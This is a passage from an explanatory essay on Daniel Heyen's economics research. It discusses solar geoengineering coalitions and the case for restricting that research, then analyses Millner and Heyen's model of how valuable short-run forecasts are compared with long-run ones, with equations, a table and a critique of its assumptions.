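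Such models also let researchers change the consent rules, such as whether existing members can refuse a newcomer. Heyen and Lehtomaa recommend them mainly for comparing governance schemes on equal terms. In *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues study stable coalitions in far more regional detail. They combine an economic model with a climate emulator and explore more than 1,800 coalition scenarios.

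In *Public GoBs* (2025), Heyen and Tavoni extend the theory to any shared gob, meaning something people want only up to a point, such as wildlife management or European defence spending. They find both free riding and free driving. Their most surprising result is that lowering the cost of contributing can make the group worse off when its members want very different amounts.

The illustration has this property as well. When $c$ falls from 2 to 0.2, the joint loss drops from 3.00 to about 1.88, but it rises again to 2.00 if $c$ then falls to zero. Cheaper cooling saves B money on what it already does, but it also leads B to cool more. B gains very little from the extra cooling, because it had already stopped where more was not worth the cost. A suffers the whole overshoot, and below $c=0.2$ the added harm to A exceeds B's savings. Heyen's dissertation had already noted this result in a discussion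 of research incentives. A programme to make solar geoengineering cheaper could therefore increase the countries' joint loss.

### Who would gain, and should anyone do the research?

These models take each country's ideal temperature as given. Heyen has also studied which countries would benefit from solar geoengineering. A 2020 study in *Nature Communications* by Harding, Ricke, Heyen, MacMartin and Moreno-Cruz concluded that it would reduce income inequality between countries. They used climate econometric models, which estimate from past data how the climate affects economic output.

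The 13 °C estimate suggests one reason for such a result. Cooling helps economies hotter than the optimum, and many poorer countries are hot. But inequality between countries can also fall because cold, rich countries lose, and the measure doesn't include inequality within countries. A more equal distribution wouldn't settle the dispute over how far to cool the planet, because the countries that lose would still have a reason to object.

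In public, Heyen has emphasised governance. The journalist Christoph Karcher interviewed Heyen for the university's research magazine in a piece headlined "World-Changing Interventions Carry Major Risks". According to RPTU's *Who has the right to alter the climate?*, the central message of Heyen's research is that technical feasibility is not enough, and that transparent international governance is essential to limit the risks and prevent geopolitical conflict. RPTU also reports that the Swiss broadcaster SRF covered the 2021 *Science* article, *Social science research to inform solar geoengineering*, in its science programme in November 2021, and that the podcast *Reviewer 2 does geoengineering* covered the paper with Lehtomaa.

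People who want to restrict the research argue that governance will come too late, because funding creates researchers and companies with an interest in deployment, and governments like to justify money they have already spent. Much of the public seems to agree. In an international survey cited in the 2013 paper, respondents agreed very strongly that research would lead to a technology that somebody would use regardless of public opinion. Critics also expect the prospect of a quick fix to weaken emission cuts.

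Heyen's models support this side more than the public statements suggest. In the 2013 paper, a ban on research is the rational choice if the next generation's bias is large or development is expensive. In the 2016 paper, a free driver may develop a technology that the world would be better off without.

The disagreement depends on whether anyone can bind the technology's eventual users. In the 2013 paper, the case for withholding the technology arises because the present generation cannot control how its successors use it. An international agreement that reliably limited future cooling would remove that reason for a ban. If no such agreement can last, Heyen's call for governance does not answer the critics. But a research ban has the same weakness, since it must restrain the country that most wants to cool, which in the illustration is the country willing to pay for the whole technology by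 itself.

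## When is a short-run forecast worth more than a long-run one?

Unlike the pesticide regulator in Heyen's dissertation, who decides once, a coastal town or a factory can revise its plans whenever a new forecast arrives. Heyen and Antony Millner asked which forecasts help such planners most. They found that accurate short-run forecasts can provide much of the benefit people expect from long-run ones, even when changing plans is costly.

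### How the paper reached Oxford's series

The work predates its connection with Oxford. Millner and Heyen (2017) presented the model that January in an LSE working paper, *Valuing predictability*. They then rewrote it as *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2018), a draft dated 30 April 2018 that Millner submitted to a French conference. In the 2017 abstract, short-run predictability "is often more important" than long-run predictability. In later versions it "can be much more important", which implies a larger difference but not that it is common.

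The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) listed the paper as Working Paper 7-2020, and the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* published it in February 2021. The journal's manuscript number begins with 2018, so Millner and Heyen probably submitted the paper before GPI listed it. EconPapers, an online index of economics research, showed four citations of the journal article by March 2025, and there is no sign of a published reply.

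The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was an Oxford research institute, open from 2018 to July 2025, that studied how people can do the most good. No available record shows how the paper entered GPI's series, but the most likely link is Millner. GPI's list of publications marks him, but not Heyen, as a research affiliate, and his staff profile at the Bren School of the University of California, Santa Barbara, lists him as a Senior Research Associate at GPI. The series also included papers by outside scholars, so the paper's inclusion is not evidence that Heyen held a post there. The authors thank colleagues, seminar audiences and funders in the acknowledgements of both the 2018 draft and the GPI version, but they don't thank GPI.

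### Following a moving target

Millner and Heyen were responding to the common inference that we need better forecasts of the distant future because it is very uncertain. In 2016, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences argued that forecasting the weather weeks or months ahead could save lives and protect property. Millner and Heyen call the inference a fallacy because it ignores what planners will learn later. They also retell a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. Arrow's colleagues found that their forecasts for the following month were no better than chance and asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

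The 2017 paper describes a more typical case. On a Sunday, the head of a relief organisation learns that a hurricane will probably reach the US East Coast on Friday. The forecast is good for Monday and poor for Friday. The organisation can start moving supplies now, knowing that better forecasts will come every day and that a late change of plan will be expensive.

In the model, time runs in steps, one for each update of the forecast. A step could be a day for the weather or a quarter for inflation. In period $n$ there is a best choice $\theta_n$, the target, which the planner does not know. The planner inherits last period's decision $X_n$ and replaces it with $X_{n+1}$, at a total loss of

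$$\tfrac12\,(X_{n+1}-\theta_n)^2+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,(X_{n+1}-X_n)^2.$$

The first term is the loss from missing the target. The second is the adjustment cost, scaled by $\alpha$. Because the change is squared, moving 10 units at once adds $50\alpha$ to the loss, while two moves of 5 add $25\alpha$ in total, so it helps to know early that a change is coming. A loss one period later counts $\beta$ times as much, where $\beta$ is the discount factor.

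One of the authors' examples is a firm whose best output depends on an uncertain price. It can manage a small increase in output with overtime, but a large one means hiring staff, buying machines and finding suppliers. With more notice, the firm can make better use of what it already has and negotiate without rushing.

At the end of every period, the planner receives a new forecast of every future target. The lead time $m$ is the number of periods between a forecast and its target. Each lead time has its own precision $\tau_m$, the inverse of the variance of the forecast error, which is constant over time. If the planner's belief about a target has precision $\lambda$, a new forecast with precision $\tau_m$ raises the belief's precision to $\lambda+\tau_m$.

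The model has an infinite horizon because a short one would favour short-run forecasts. With only two periods, the planner would get two forecasts made one period ahead but only one made two periods ahead.

The planner's best decision is a weighted average of the inherited position and all the expected targets. If $\mu_t$ is the expected target $t$ periods from now, then

$$X_{n+1}=aX_n+\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}b_t\mu_t,\qquad b_t=\frac{a}{\alpha}(a\beta)^t,$$

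where $a$ is the solution between 0 and 1 of

$$a=\alpha(1-a)(1-a\beta).$$

The online appendix to the published article, Millner and Heyen's *Prediction*, has the same rule and coefficients. If adjustment is free, $a$ is zero and the planner moves to this period's expected target. With $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=0.95$, the inherited position gets 57.6% of the weight, this period's expected target 19.2%, the next period's 10.5% and the following period's 5.7%.

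Suppose this planner stands at 0 and expects the target to jump to 10 and stay there. If the jump comes this period, the planner moves to 4.2. If it comes next period, the planner moves to 2.3 now, even though that means missing the current target. If it is ten periods away, the planner moves to just 0.01.

### What a small gain in precision is worth

Millner and Heyen first suppose that forecasts are so imprecise that they barely change what the planner believes. Extra precision at one lead time then has almost no effect on the value of precision at another. The authors also assume that uncertainty grows steadily with distance, so that the squared precision of the planner's prior beliefs falls by a factor $\phi$ at each step. With $\phi=0.9$, the variance grows by about 5% a step. The value of a small gain in precision at lead time $m$, relative to the same gain one step ahead, is

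$$R_m=\underbrace{\beta^{m-1}}_{\text{discounting}}\;\underbrace{\left(\frac1\phi\right)^{m-1}}_{\text{uncertainty}}\;\underbrace{\frac{1-(a^2\beta)^m}{1-a^2\beta}}_{\text{early warning}}.$$

The discounting factor shrinks with lead time because later events count for less. The uncertainty factor grows because the planner knows less about more distant events, so a little extra precision reduces the variance more. The early-warning factor also grows, since a forecast that comes ten steps ahead can improve ten decisions before the event is over, and it grows faster when adjustment is expensive.

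With $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=0.95$, the formula gives these values:

| Lead time | Discounting | Uncertainty (φ = 0.9) | Early warning | Relative value (φ = 0.9) | Relative value (φ = 1) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 2.58 | 1.46 | 2.38 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 7.40 | 1.46 | 4.08 | 0.55 |

When uncertainty grows at the assumed rate, a small gain ten steps ahead is worth about 2.4 times as much as the same gain one step ahead, and the ratio keeps rising at longer lead times. When the distant future is no more uncertain than the near future ($\phi=1$), a gain is worth most three steps ahead, though it would be worth most one step ahead if $\alpha$ were below about 0.4.

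The figure of 2.4 is correct for a forecast that the planner receives only once. Millner and Heyen also apply it to forecasts that arrive every period, which is a mistake when $\phi$ is smaller than $\beta$, as it is here. The mistake is easy to see when adjustment is free, because early warning then has no value. A stream of ten-step forecasts covers the same events as a stream of one-step forecasts, except that it misses the first nine, so it can't be worth more, but the formula gives it 1.63 times the value.

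For repeated forecasts, the formula holds only if $\phi$ is larger than $\beta$. Millner and Heyen imposed that condition in 2017 but dropped it in the 2018 draft, and the published appendix still uses the formula without it. If $\phi$ is smaller than $\beta$, the discounting and uncertainty factors should cancel out in the limit they use, leaving only early warning. The ten-step gain is then worth about 1.46 times the one-step gain, not 2.4 times. The value still rises with lead time, as they concluded, but hardly at all after the first few steps. This doesn't affect their main argument, because they use the calculation only as a naive baseline.

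### How later forecasts replace earlier ones

Even the corrected figure overstates the value of a long-run forecast, because it leaves out what the planner will learn in the meantime. Suppose the planner's belief about a distant target has a variance of 1, and a ten-step forecast with precision 1 cuts it to 0.5. Nine periods later, a one-step forecast with precision 9 cuts it to 0.091. Without the early forecast, the variance would have been 0.1, so the early forecast makes almost no difference to the last decision before the event.

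It could still have helped with the nine decisions before that, but most of them hardly depend on the distant target. When $\alpha=3$, the last three of the ten decisions account for 97% of the early-warning factor. Forecasts one, two and three steps ahead also arrive in time for those decisions.

To measure this substitution, Millner and Heyen gave the planner a fixed total precision to divide among all lead times and calculated the best split numerically. In the main case, this budget equals the precision of the planner's initial belief about the current period. With $\beta=0.95$ and $\phi=0.9$, most of the budget goes to forecasts one to four steps ahead. Higher adjustment costs shift some of it further out, but very little goes beyond ten steps. The result is similar for $\phi=1$, so the rate at which uncertainty grows matters much less than the first formula suggested. Without adjustment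 costs, the planner would put the whole budget on one-step forecasts.

The result depends on how much the forecasts add to what the planner already believes. When the authors made the budget 50 times larger, the growth of prior uncertainty no longer affected the split. When they made it 50 times smaller, the forecasts could hardly replace each other, and for $\phi=0.9$ more of the budget went to long lead times. They call the small-budget case unrealistic because people's beliefs about something like climate change come largely from forecasts. This argument is convincing for climate and weather, but less so for questions on which forecasters barely improve on guesswork, although no forecast is worth much for those questions.

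The 2017 paper also has an empirical application, which the 2018 draft leaves out. Millner and Heyen examined 45 years of improvements in forecasts of Atlantic hurricane paths. Errors had fallen most at the longest lead times, but for many decision-makers, most of the gain in value came from the smaller improvements at short and medium lead times.

In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), Millner said planners should think about what they will probably know when they make later decisions, and "keep conscious of the fact that you can always adjust". Millner doubted that the poor quality of long-run forecasts is by itself a reason to spend money on improving them.

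### How far the argument reaches

The claim that short-run forecasts are worth more "even if adjustment costs are large" depends on what counts as large. Millner and Heyen describe $\alpha=3$ as fairly large because a planner would follow less than 10% of the variance of a target that jumped at random every period. But many targets move and then stay at the new level. If the target shifts once without warning, a planner with $\alpha=3$ closes 42% of the remaining gap each period and 81% of the original gap within three periods. At $\alpha=8$, the highest value in the appendix's budget calculations, the planner still closes 81% within five periods.

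A railway network or a pension system may need many more forecast updates than that to change course. With $\alpha=100$, about 27% of the weight on expected targets falls on those at least ten steps away, compared with 0.2% at $\alpha=3$. Short-run forecasts might still be worth more to planners of these systems, but the finding about one to four steps can't be applied to them.

In the model, building a flood wall one metre too low also costs exactly as much as building it one metre too high, and a miss is no worse in a bad year than in a good one. The planner therefore considers only the expected target and never adds a safety margin, however uncertain the future is. Real planners do add margins, and a good long-run forecast could save them from paying for one they don't need. A good short-run forecast might do the same if they can raise the wall later. The authors present their model as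 a symmetric baseline and expect other loss functions to be hard to solve.

They also assume that the targets are independent, so learning about one period reveals nothing about the next. They need this because otherwise a forecast for one date would also be a forecast for the others, and nobody could assign its value to a single lead time. Sea level and population are not independent from one period to the next. If a town can learn a lot about the next decade's sea level from this decade's, then short-run forecasts and plain measurements also improve its view of the long run, which strengthens the case for short-run forecasts. But a reliable long-run trend would equally improve the town's view of every year in between, and it is hard to tell in general which effect would be larger.

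The planner cannot influence the target either. Millner and Heyen therefore think the model suits a small country or a firm adapting to climate change locally, but not the world deciding how far to cut emissions, because those cuts change the climate being forecast. For the same reason, it doesn't suit a country deciding how far to cool the planet. The result would be most useful for local adaptation, because climate models predict global changes much better than local ones.

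In the precision budget, a unit of precision costs the same at every lead time, and the planner builds the forecasting system from nothing. A research funder starts with an existing system and has to consider what the next improvement would cost. The authors point out that better measurements of current conditions can often improve short-run forecasts, whereas long-run ones may need new science. That supports their conclusion unless the short-run forecasts are already very good, because the more accurate a forecast is, the less another unit of precision reduces its error. According to the American Economic Association, five-day weather forecasts are now as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980.

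The argument is hardest to defend for irreversible choices. In the model, going back costs no more than going forward, so a planner can always correct a mistake gradually. But a farmer who has planted the wrong crop is stuck with it for the season, and a better forecast in the second month comes too late. The authors accept that such one-off decisions need forecasts with the right lead time, which is very long for a reservoir that will stand for 80 years.

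If the planner can delay an irreversible choice, short-run forecasts become useful again, because they may arrive before the last safe date to commit. Their value then depends on how much the planner loses by waiting. Near a tipping point of the kind Heyen later studied, waiting for a better forecast could itself cause the loss the planner wants to avoid.

Some choices, such as where to put a factory, fall between these extremes because planners can change them only at a large fixed cost. The authors could not solve the model for such costs. They expect discounting to decide which forecasts matter most, since planners who face a fixed cost save nothing by adjusting gradually. This probably underrates long-run forecasts. A firm that moves its factory once every 20 years has to choose a site that suits the whole period, and a better forecast in year five is of little use if acting on it means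 paying for another move.
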